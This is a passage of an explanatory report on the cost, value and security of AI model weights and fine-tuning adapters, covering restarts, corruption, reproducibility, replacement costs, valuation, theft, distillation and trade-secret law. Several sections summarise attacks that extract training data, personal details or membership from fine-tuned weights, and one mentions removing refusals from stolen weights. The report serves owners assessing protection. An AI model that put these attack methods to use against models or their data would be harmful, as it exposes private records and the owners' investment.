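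The formula also leaves out the time needed to restart. Loading the checkpoint and data alone took an average of 33 minutes on Lablup's cluster. Failures increase in proportion to the number of processors, so restart time matters most on the largest clusters. On a cluster of 100,000 processors, a ten-minute restart costs about $42,000, and Salpekar and colleagues expect 80 failures a day. At that scale, an owner gains more from faster restarts than from a better saving interval.

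Corruption can cost much more than a crash because nobody may notice it for days. Training continues from the damaged weights, and every checkpoint saved in the meantime is damaged too. On the Llama 3 cluster, corruption that went unnoticed for ten days would waste:

16,384 × 240 hours × $2.50 = $9.8 million

That is about 1,500 times the cost of an average crash on the same cluster with the same saving interval. The difference comes entirely from how far back the last good checkpoint was.

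Such corruption happens by accident. In a training job on about 32,000 processors, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to numerical errors on seven machines. Some of these errors had silently altered the model, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Leaving the Llama 3 cluster idle for two days during such an investigation would add another $2 million.

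The owner can go back ten days only if it still has a checkpoint from before the corruption. If it has deleted every checkpoint older than a week, it has to restart from the beginning, which near the end of the run would cost about $50 million instead of $9.8 million. Keeping some older copies takes little space. A full checkpoint of the 102-billion-weight model in Lablup's study takes about 1.3 TB, so one copy a day for a month would fill 39 TB, less than 2 per cent of that cluster's storage.

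### Why a second run gives a different model

Even with the same data, code and settings, a second run will not normally reproduce the lost weights exactly. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data randomly. The owner can repeat both if it recorded the seeds, the numbers from which the program generates its random choices. But processors may also add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences grow over many training steps.

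To find faulty machines, Salpekar and colleagues did get repeated runs to match on single machines. They had to fix which data was used at each step, switch off some of the optimizations that make training fast, and limit the software to methods that always give the same result. On a whole cluster, a developer would probably have to accept slower training for months to make an exact repeat possible.

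Most owners would be satisfied with an equally good model, and the available evidence suggests that retraining would usually produce one. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes, with only the seed varying within each size. The runs developed in very similar ways, though a few were outliers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that changing either the starting weights or the data order alone produces nearly as much variation as changing both. Recording the seed for only one of them would therefore do little to help an owner reproduce the original model.

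Training runs with similar average scores can differ more on a single task. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with different seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points across a range of tasks. On a separate test of grammar, they differed by up to 1.6 points.

Another experiment resembles losing the last part of a run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion weights at 90 per cent of its training and completed the training three times on different data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but scores on a test of everyday knowledge ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Fine-tuning results also vary. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating the same fine-tuning with new seeds changed the results by about twice the test's sampling error.

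All these models are tiny compared with frontier models, which hardly anyone can afford to train twice just to measure the difference. The outliers in *PolyPythias* are a reason to budget for a failed second attempt. The differences on single tasks are a reason to repeat the safety tests in full, since a model with the same average score could still respond differently to a particular dangerous request.

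Even an equally good replacement would force the owner and its customers to retrain every adapter built on the original.

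## Are fine-tuning outputs cheap to replace?

An owner who still has the data and settings can often retrain a small adapter for less than $100 of computing. Other fine-tuning outputs are much more expensive to replace. Expert-written examples can cost far more than the computing, and large-scale reinforcement learning can take millions of dollars of processor time. If the provider has withdrawn the base model, the owner may be unable to repeat the training. Theft poses a separate risk that retraining cannot fix, because fine-tuned weights can reveal part of their training data.

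### How adapters differ from full fine-tuning

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning may change every number in every matrix.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way to make an adapter, leaves the original matrices as they are. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the training program creates two thin matrices. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the program can add it as a correction:

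new W = W + constant × B × A

Training changes only B and A. The number r is the rank, and a higher rank gives the adapter more room to learn. B holds r × d numbers and A holds r × k, so the adapter adds r(d + k) numbers for this matrix. At rank 16, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs:

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers

Full fine-tuning would adjust all 16.8 million numbers in the matrix, so LoRA trains 0.8 per cent as many.

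The paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021), reports that for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and training memory by a factor of three. Much of the memory saving comes from storing optimizer state only for the adapter's weights.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an American AI company, examines when such a small file can do the same job as full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512. Adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but learned less efficiently when the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, reports that LoRA needs about 67 per cent as much computing as full fine-tuning.

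The result for reinforcement learning makes sense given how little information the training signal carries. A written example gives the model something to learn from at nearly every word, while an attempt at a maths problem may yield a single bit, right or wrong. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each gave about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model holds 3 million numbers. Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could also have held what DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, but did not test this at full scale. At 2 bytes per number, the rank-1 adapter takes up 6 megabytes however long the training lasts, so a file's size is a poor guide to the cost of regenerating it.

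### Computing, data and testing in three cases

The computing needed to train a small adapter costs very little. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn as they work, reports two supervised fine-tuning runs that took 12 and 30 GPU-hours, or $24 and $60 at $2 per GPU-hour. Two reinforcement-learning runs cost $76 and $108. These figures exclude the final evaluation and the runs that the researchers discarded.

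*Spotlight* (2026) compared prices at three large cloud companies in June 2026. Renting an Nvidia H100 processor cost an average of $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 as spot capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice. Even at the on-demand price, 30 hours would cost only about $300.

Longer reinforcement learning on a small model costs more. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours per run for models with 7 to 8 billion weights, or roughly $700 to $2,900 at the H100 prices in *Spotlight*. Comparing different settings took another run of about the same length each time. An owner who had lost the settings and needed ten trials to find good ones would spend $7,000 to $29,000 before training the replacement.

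Data and testing usually cost more than this. Suppose the insurer from the first section trained its adapter on 2,000 past claims, and employees spent 100 hours choosing and correcting them. At $50 an hour, the data cost $5,000. Testing the adapter and getting it approved took another 100 hours. The insurer must repeat the testing even if the data survives.

The gap can be wider when the data comes from experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* works through a hypothetical example in which a developer tunes a 70-billion-weight model on human preferences. Training takes 10,000 steps of 45 seconds each on 64 processors, rented at $1.20 an hour:

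10,000 × 45 ÷ 3,600 × 64 × $1.20 = $9,600

If doctors make 5,000 preference comparisons at half an hour each and charge $150 an hour, the ratings cost $375,000, which is 39 times the cost of the computing.

Large-scale reinforcement learning is different because the model generates most of its own training material, which takes a lot of processor time. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one attempt at a frontier training task averages about 100,000 tokens. It values these tokens at $15 per million, the price customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, because the developer could have sold the same processor time. At that price, one attempt costs $1.50, and 320 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would cost $4.8 million in computing.

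Mechanize expected spending per task to grow about fivefold within a year, which would raise the bill to $24 million. The company sells such tasks, so it has an interest in persuading developers that computing is too expensive to waste on cheap tasks.

The tasks run in simulated environments, such as copies of shopping websites where an AI agent can practise. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, puts the price of a simulated website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million. The largest developers may own far more. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year. Developers reuse the environments for later models, so the environments would normally survive the loss of one model's weights.

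The table puts the three examples side by side. The costs of testing and approval are assumptions, and the totals leave out lost income.

| | Insurer's adapter | Model tuned on doctors' ratings | Large-scale reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $60 | $9,600 | $4.8 million |
| Testing and approval | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total if only the output is lost** | $5,060 | $59,600 | $5.3 million |
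| Data or environments | $5,000 | $375,000 | $6 million |
| **Total if these are lost too** | $10,060 | $434,600 | $11.3 million |

If only the output is lost, computing makes up 1 per cent of the insurer's bill, 16 per cent for the model tuned on doctors' ratings and 91 per cent for large-scale reinforcement learning. Replacing the model tuned on ratings costs about a seventh as much if the ratings survive as it does if they are lost.

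The estimate should also include the cost of delay, as it does for a base model. If the insurer's approval process takes four weeks and the adapter saves $1,000 per working day, waiting costs $20,000, four times the other replacement costs combined. A spare copy of the adapter would avoid both the wait and the new tests, and storing a few hundred megabytes costs almost nothing.

### Dependence on the base model

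Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *From LoRA to Language* that an adapter trained for a Qwen model will not load on a Llama model, or on a model available only through an online interface.

This gives some protection to customers who fine-tune a closed model on its provider's servers. A thief who copied the adapter could not run it without also stealing the provider's base weights. Stealing the customer's login details would be more useful, since the thief could then use the tuned model until somebody noticed. Account security therefore matters more to these customers than keeping the file secret.

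The same dependence is a risk for the customer. According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, fine-tuned versions of a model shut down together with the base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the schedule lists the notice date for these two as 14 October 2026, only three months before the shutdown. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for longer.

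Customers cannot count on retraining there either. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and in July closed it to those who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs. A backup of the adapter would not help, even if the customer could get one.

The customer can take the training data elsewhere. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, invited customers to bring their data and fine-tune GPT-4o again on its own service, where tuned versions are due to run until 31 March 2027. Moving there gives customers less than three months of extra use. For customers of hosted models, it is therefore more important to back up the data and a good set of tests than the output.

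Little may be lost by retiring a fine-tuned model if a newer model makes the tuning unnecessary. OpenAI gave this as a reason for closing the platform, describing newer base models as "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models" in an e-mail quoted by the software company Tessl. This is plausible for an adapter trained to produce a style or reply format, but less convincing for one trained on private information that a new base model lacks.

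An owner who trains an adapter for an open-weight model can keep a copy of the exact base model and run the two together indefinitely. A thief who steals the adapter can also download the base model to get a working system. With full fine-tuning, the thief doesn't need the download, because the stolen weights are already a complete model.

Some of an adapter's benefit can also be transferred to a model that cannot load it. Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent run a base model with and without an adapter for simulated household tasks, then write instructions based on the differences. The instructions recovered 58 to 71 per cent of the adapter's benefit. On a Llama model that could not load the adapter, they raised the success rate from 5 to 55 per cent.

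When an agent could guess the right behaviour, trial and error without the adapter produced instructions that were just as good. The adapter was a source of knowledge only when its behaviour was hard to guess, which is also when an owner would most want to keep it secret.

### What fine-tuned weights reveal about their training data

The subject of the training data is the easiest thing for a thief to find out. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a model with 0.8 billion weights, using 18 public datasets from five areas such as medicine and computer code. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify the area for adapters trained on datasets that were new to it. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 64 per cent of the time using the models' answers to neutral questions, and 61 per cent using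 their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text.

Rane got 42 per cent from simple statistics of the weights, but with so few datasets this could be chance. Other evidence suggests that the weights alone carry information about the training data. In *W2T* (2026), a simple classifier given only an adapter's weights could predict properties of that data, such as the facial features in a set of photographs.

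Access to the base model reveals more about how a model was fine-tuned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with narrow training, for example on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. An AI agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models when given information about how each model's activations differed from those of its base model. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with ten times as many exchanges. Someone who has stolen the weights can make this comparison, unlike an ordinary customer.

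The traces seem to come from training on a single theme. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad training for conversation, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces from narrowly trained models. In one of the three models they tried, the mixing also made the model learn the intended material noticeably less well. A company that fine-tunes on one kind of document is closer to the narrow case.

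A fine-tuned model can also leak facts about its training data as a whole. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) inferred such properties from models fine-tuned on medical conversations. The paper's examples of confidential properties include patient demographics and how common a disease is. For the insurer, the equivalent might be the share of claims it rejects, which removing customers' names from the data would not hide.

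A thief who wants to train a new model may not need the original data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the base and fine-tuned weights to choose 1,000 passages from public text as a substitute for the private training set. They then trained a new model on the substitute and compared it with models trained on randomly chosen passages or on the real data.

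| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 66% correct | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Judging film reviews | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The chosen passages worked well for the news task but recovered much less of the benefit in the other two. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. On ordinary web text, it was 3.3 after training on random passages, 2.3 after training on chosen ones and 2.0 after training on the real data. The largest model had 3 billion weights and the texts were at most 64 tokens long, so the method may work less well on long, specialised documents. It also finds text similar to the private records, not the records themselves. But a thief who can build a usable substitute gets some of the commercial benefit of the data without breaking into the system that stores it.

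Recovering the actual content is harder and depends strongly on how the owner trained the model. Swadha and colleagues tried to reconstruct instruction documents from adapters. When training had stored the document itself in the adapter, they recovered 39 to 44 per cent of its key instructions. When the adapter had learned only from answers shaped by the document, which is more common in practice, they recovered 1 to 2 per cent.

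Fine-tuned models leak personal details at a low but measurable rate. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, added invented people to medical and legal conversations and fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on them. They then tried to recover each person's details from the name alone. With 50 guesses on the medical data, they found the right e-mail address in 15.9 per cent of cases, compared with 7.9 per cent for the base model, and the right home city in 15.7 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent. They almost never found the date of birth.

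Larger models leaked more. When the attacker also had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the share of e-mail addresses recovered within five guesses by 13.8 percentage points for a model with 14 billion weights and by 4.8 points for one with 7 billion. It made no difference for one with 3 billion.

These attacks needed the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, but not the weights. A provider can withhold most of these probabilities, whereas someone with a stolen copy of the model can see them all and make unlimited guesses. But withholding probabilities does not fully prevent the attacks. Google's interface for a fine-tuned Gemini model gave only the 20 most likely options at each step, and fine-tuning still raised the recovery rate for e-mail addresses from 5.5 to 13.2 per cent.

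An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, even without learning any details. If the data came from a cancer clinic, that alone exposes a patient's illness. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tested three models on news articles, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of articles from outside the training set. The attack detected 83 to 99 per cent of the training articles after full fine-tuning, but only 1.5 to 18 per cent after training with adapters.

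Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that adapters also reproduced far less training text than full fine-tuning did. When each scientific paper appeared 20 times in the training data, more than half of the passages generated by a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 model paraphrased that data, while the rate for adapters stayed close to zero.

Adapters are not necessarily safe. On a different set of news articles, Ilić and colleagues detected 47 per cent of the training records in a model tuned with an adapter. Swadha and colleagues' results show that an adapter can hold much of a document if training puts it there.

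### Which secrecy class should an output start in?

A fine-tuning output should start in at least the same secrecy class as the most sensitive data used to train it. Not every output reveals much of that data, but the owner usually doesn't know how much a particular file reveals, and a thief can keep the file until better methods appear. On one fully fine-tuned GPT-2 model, the best earlier method detected 17.5 per cent of the training records, while the method of Ilić and colleagues detected 66.3 per cent, so an owner relying on the earlier method would have seriously underestimated the risk.

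A model's training data determines only its minimum security class. The model may deserve a higher class because of what it cost or what it can do. Reinforcement learning on public maths problems uses no secret data, but the resulting model may be worth millions of dollars. The data may also deserve more protection than the output, for example if it would be impossible to collect again.

The rule also covers old files. An adapter for a model the owner no longer uses has no business value, but anyone who can still get the base model can study the adapter. The owner should delete such adapters, as well as checkpoints from the middle of a fine-tuning run, or keep them in their original class.

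A guarantee from the training method would be good evidence for lowering the class. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any single record can affect the finished model, mainly by adding noise during training. Furukawa and Oprea describe it as stronger than removing personal details beforehand, but they cite earlier work in which models became much less useful at the levels of protection personal data needs. A guarantee for single records also doesn't hide facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the insurer's rejection rate.

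Without a guarantee, the owner can test the finished file for leaks. The owner should assume that the attacker has the weights and the base model, because theft would provide them. The owner should also compare the results with the base model's, as Furukawa and Oprea did, since some details are easy to guess without any leak. One practical method is to add invented customers to the training data and try to recover them after training. Each kind of secret needs its own test, because failing to recover e-mail addresses doesn't show that an attacker couldn't work out the rejection rate or build a substitute dataset.

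Removing personal details before training helps, but is not enough on its own. The automatic tool that Furukawa and Oprea tried missed nearly half of the mentions of places. It also made the model less useful. In 36 per cent of the medical tasks that required personal details, the reply contained a placeholder instead of the detail. Using an adapter, removing duplicates and mixing in unrelated text are also sensible precautions, but an owner should check that they worked before relying on them.

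Good test results might justify letting more of the insurer's engineers copy the adapter, but not publishing it, because the insurer could not withdraw the file if a better method later recovered customers' details from it.

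## What are weights worth to their owner and to a thief?

Weights are worth to their owner the profit it would lose if it no longer had them, or if someone else had them too. They are worth no more to a thief than the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same ability. Both values can differ greatly from the cost of training, and both usually start to fall within months of a model's release.

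### Three ways to put a price on a model

Accountants and courts value intangible assets, such as patents and trade secrets, in three ways. Under the cost approach, an asset is worth what it would cost to build an equivalent. The market approach uses the prices buyers have paid for similar assets, and the income approach adds up the profit the asset should bring in over the rest of its life.

For a model, the cost approach gives the regeneration cost, which should be based on current methods rather than what the owner originally paid. The market approach is hard to apply because developers of closed models sell answers and keep the weights, so few sales exist to compare. The best available price is often that of a similar open-weight model, which is zero. Where there are no sales, a valuer can estimate the licence fee that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on, which American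 courts call a reasonable royalty.

The income approach needs a forecast of how quickly profit will shrink. If it halves at regular intervals, the total over the model's life is:

value = monthly profit at the start × months to halve ÷ 0.69

A model's value is its current monthly profit times the number of months that profit takes to halve, divided by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A model that earns $10 million a month after running costs, with profit halving every six months, is worth about $87 million. If profit halves every three months, it is worth about $43 million.

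The table applies the cost and income approaches to the $54 million model from the section on training costs, assuming it earns this $10 million a month at release and that profit halves every six months. The model's figures include only the computing for its final training run. The last column shows the insurer's adapter, which cost $10,060 and saves $1,000 per working day.

| | Model at release | Same model 18 months later | Insurer's adapter |
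|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner spent | $54 million | $54 million | $10,060 |
| Cost of an equivalent with current methods | $54 million | $4–19 million | $10,060 |
| Income still to come | $87 million | $11 million | $250,000 in one year |

After 18 months, the model's remaining income is one fifth of what the owner has spent on it. If a free model of the same quality appears, that income could drop to almost nothing. The adapter is worth 25 times its cost because somebody else paid for the base model, and a little extra training made that model useful for a job the insurer does every day.

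If somebody deleted the adapter, the insurer would lose about $25,000 rather than $250,000, provided it still had the means to retrain. The $25,000 covers retraining, testing and the wait for approval.

### Do models earn back their development cost?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that each model is profitable on its own, and that AI companies lose money only because they are already paying for a larger successor. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) gives Amodei's example of a $100 million training run that brings in $200 million of revenue.

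Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI. OpenAI does not publish accounts for single models, so they looked at all the company's sales from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. They estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on computing to serve users, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that.

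OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5. At a gross profit of $500 million a month, it would have needed ten months to earn this back, but it replaced the model after four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months of the launch.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of which research to count is somewhat arbitrary. Some of the $5 billion will help later models, and some earlier spending helped GPT-5. The revenue also includes older models such as GPT-4o. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how short a leading model's most profitable period can be than of the exact value of GPT-5's weights. Sevilla and colleagues suggest treating frontier models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure".

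Amodei's example also compares the training cost with revenue before subtracting running costs. At the gross margin estimated for GPT-5, about 30 per cent, $200 million of revenue would leave $60 million, which does not cover a $100 million training run. It could be covered if the margin were higher or the model earned revenue for longer.

An owner deciding how well to guard a model can ignore what it has already spent on research. That money is gone whether or not anyone steals the weights, so theft puts only future profit at risk.

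### How quickly does the value fade?

An asset's shelf life is how long it keeps most of its value before better or cheaper substitutes appear. If the value halves at regular intervals, then:

value after t months = starting value × (½)<sup>t ÷ months to halve</sup>

An asset worth $200 million that halves every six months is worth $25 million after 18 months, because 18 months contain three halvings.

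Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) suggests the decline could be faster. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half every 3.2 months. The table shows how much the assumed rate matters.

| Age of the asset | Halves every 12 months | Halves every 6 months | Falls 13-fold a year |
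|---|---|---|---|
| New | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 6 months | $141 million | $100 million | $55 million |
| 12 months | $100 million | $50 million | $15 million |
| 18 months | $71 million | $25 million | $4 million |

The last column probably exaggerates how fast weights lose value. Epoch AI measured the cost of getting answers of a certain quality, and that cost can fall partly because computing gets cheaper, which also lowers the owner's running costs. Suppose an owner charges $3 per million tokens and spends $2 on computing. If both figures halve, the profit per million tokens falls from $1 to 50 cents, but the owner's total profit stays the same if customers use twice as many tokens.

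Prices can also be a poor guide to what a model could earn, because investors are covering part of the cost. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares today's AI prices with the cheap taxi rides that venture capital once subsidized, and predicts that the subsidies will end as AI companies come under pressure to make a profit.

Customers may leave sooner or later than prices suggest. Someone who needs the best programming model might switch the week a better one appears, even if the old one is cheaper. A company that has built and tested its software around a model may stay for years.

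Open-weight models set a more definite limit on how long a closed model's weights keep their value, because once an open model matches the closed one, anyone can get the same ability without paying for a licence. By the estimate from Bengio and colleagues cited earlier, even the best closed models are matched in less than a year. A model with an unusual speciality could keep its lead for longer, and a narrow fine-tune that depends on private data may have no public substitute.

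A thief's copy also loses value over time. If the value of the $200 million asset halves every six months, someone who steals it on the day of its release and needs three months to get it working will then have an asset worth $141 million. Stealing a finished model before its release would avoid that delay.

### The owner's loss and the thief's gain

What an owner loses in a theft is the part of its profit that depended on nobody else having the weights.

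Suppose a model brings in $30 million a month and costs $20 million to run, and a thief opens a competing service. If the thief takes a tenth of the customers, the owner's revenue and running costs both fall by a tenth, and its monthly profit drops from $10 million to $9 million. If the owner then cuts its prices by 10 per cent to keep the remaining customers, profit drops to $6.3 million. The price cut does more damage than the lost customers because the margin is thin. If profit halves every six months, the owner loses about $32 million of the $87 million in profit it would have made over the life of the model.

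An American case gives some idea of what exclusivity can be worth. According to IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025), a jury awarded $452 million to a medical device company whose secrets had been stolen. The award later fell to $59.4 million in exchange for a permanent injunction, a court order against using the secrets. The difference of about $393 million is only a loose guide to the value of exclusivity, because the jury's figure may have been too high. An AI developer could not count on the same remedy if the thief were in a country that ignores American court orders.

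The thief's gain can be much larger or smaller than the owner's loss. A thief who publishes the weights online out of spite earns nothing, while the owner loses exclusivity. A company that uses stolen weights in a country where the owner does no business might gain a great deal without taking any customers from the owner.

Stolen weights are worth no more to a thief than the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same ability, after allowing for any difference in time. Most would-be thieves have four other ways to get it.

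In the earlier example, training would cost an outsider $293 million to $617 million, plus data, and take about a year. People usually mean this figure when they say that a thief saves the cost of development.

Open-weight models are free to download, so a thief who would be satisfied with last year's abilities gains hardly anything by stealing a model. A thief who wants this year's abilities gains a head start, and its value depends on what the thief can do with it. If the thief could earn $5 million a month from the lead, and open models catch up within a year, the theft is worth at most $60 million, however much the model cost to train.

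Stealing weights to avoid paying for access may save little money. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was charging $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model, and that the price was due to rise to $3.48 at the end of May 2026. Even at the higher price, a billion output tokens would cost $3,480, which is too little to justify breaking into a data centre. A heavy user would save more, but a thief also has to pay for computing. If the provider's gross margin is 30 per cent and the thief's computing costs as much as the provider's, the thief saves only 30 cents of every dollar that a customer pays.

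*Distillation.* The thief could also train another model on the protected model's answers, which may be much cheaper than training from scratch.

These limits apply only if the alternative does the same job. Paid access does not work for someone planning an attack that the provider would notice and block, and an open model cannot replace a closed one that is clearly ahead. The limit is therefore highest for new models with rare abilities and for thieves whom no provider would serve.

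An owner needs to estimate both its own loss and the thief's gain. Its loss determines how much protection is worth buying, and the thief's gain helps it predict who will try to steal the weights and how much they will spend.

### Why guard the weights if rivals can distil them?

Locking up the weights may look pointless if a competitor can cheaply acquire a model's abilities by asking it questions. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the collection would have cost roughly $480,000.

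Training on it would cost even less. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to process 32 billion tokens once, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token. That takes about 15,000 GPU-hours, or $38,000, on H800 processors at 25 per cent utilization. The company would also need a good base model, engineers and several attempts, but the total would still be tiny compared with the hundreds of millions in the training example.

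On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, published a joint warning with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the agencies as calling such campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

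The warning identifies the American models that each company allegedly targeted. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also say that operators switched automatically to another route whenever a provider blocked one. The agencies argue that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure excludes what it spent on data obtained by distillation.

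OpenAI had made a similar complaint in February. It told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, Just Security reports.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the September warning as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In April the embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

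The developers have a commercial interest in making these accusations, and the American government competes with China over AI. The numbers of accounts and the lists of targeted models are specific enough to make large-scale collection plausible. They don't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from it, since a developer could collect millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to its own research.

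Distillation also doesn't copy everything a model can do. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of the American models this way, although they could build similar ones and sell them for less. This admission is more credible because a government trying to raise the alarm had little reason to play down what the copies could do.

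A distiller usually cannot see the reasoning a model works through before it answers, because providers often hide it. The September warning describes prompts that ask a model to imagine and narrate its reasoning after the fact, but that account may differ from the original reasoning. A distiller also learns little about subjects on which the model refuses to answer, while a thief with the weights can remove those refusals.

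Distillation does not reproduce the original model's weights, so the original's adapters will not normally work on the copy. A distiller also cannot study the private training data by comparing the original's weights with those of its base model.

A provider can interfere with distillation while it is happening by closing accounts, limiting the number of questions and sharing warnings with competitors. The three agencies also suggest secretly altering the answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plans will deter Chinese developers. Even imperfect defences can slow a distiller down, but an owner cannot degrade a stolen copy of the weights.

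Distillation therefore weakens the commercial case for guarding the weights of a model that anyone can query. It lowers both the thief's gain and the value of exclusivity to the owner, and it makes account monitoring more important. Outsiders can't collect answers from an unreleased model, so its weights keep their full value to a thief.

### Avoided cost in trade-secret law

Courts have been valuing stolen trade secrets for decades. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can claim its own losses plus any unjust gain by the thief that those losses do not already cover, or it can claim a reasonable royalty instead. Some courts measure the unjust gain by avoided cost, meaning the research and development spending that the thief saved. This is close to valuing stolen weights by the training cost that the thief saves.

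*Syntel v. TriZetto* shows how far apart the measures can be. Syntel, once a subcontractor of the software company TriZetto, used TriZetto's secrets to upgrade one large customer's software. Syntel earned $823,899 in profit on the work, and TriZetto's expert estimated TriZetto's lost profits at $8.5 million. The expert also calculated a royalty of $142 million, half the relevant development costs. The jury awarded the full $285 million in development costs that Syntel had avoided, about 350 times Syntel's profit.

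The Second Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in New York, threw out that award because TriZetto still had its secrets, they were as valuable as before, and an injunction stopped Syntel from using them again. The judges also noted that TriZetto often let other companies use the secrets for free. They said avoided costs might be due in other cases, for example if the thief had built a competing product, destroyed the secret's value or could not be stopped from profiting in future.

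TriZetto won $70 million for lost profits at a second trial on damages, according to the law firm Farella's commentary *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*. Even the owner's loss was evidently hard to measure.

The Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took a different view in a dispute between Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) and Tata Consultancy Services. Tata had used CSC's secrets to develop its own insurance software. CSC's expert estimated Tata's gain at $56.2 million from avoided costs and $55.5 million from expected profits. The court held that an owner can recover a thief's unjust gain without proving any further harm. It reasoned that if a thief saves $1 million and keeps using the secret, paying $1 million only puts the thief where it would have been without stealing.

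But the judges objected to combining that payment with a ban on using the product, reasoning that a company that has paid the full cost of developing software should be able to use it. They kept the award and told the lower court to narrow the injunction so that Tata could use its software but not CSC's secrets.

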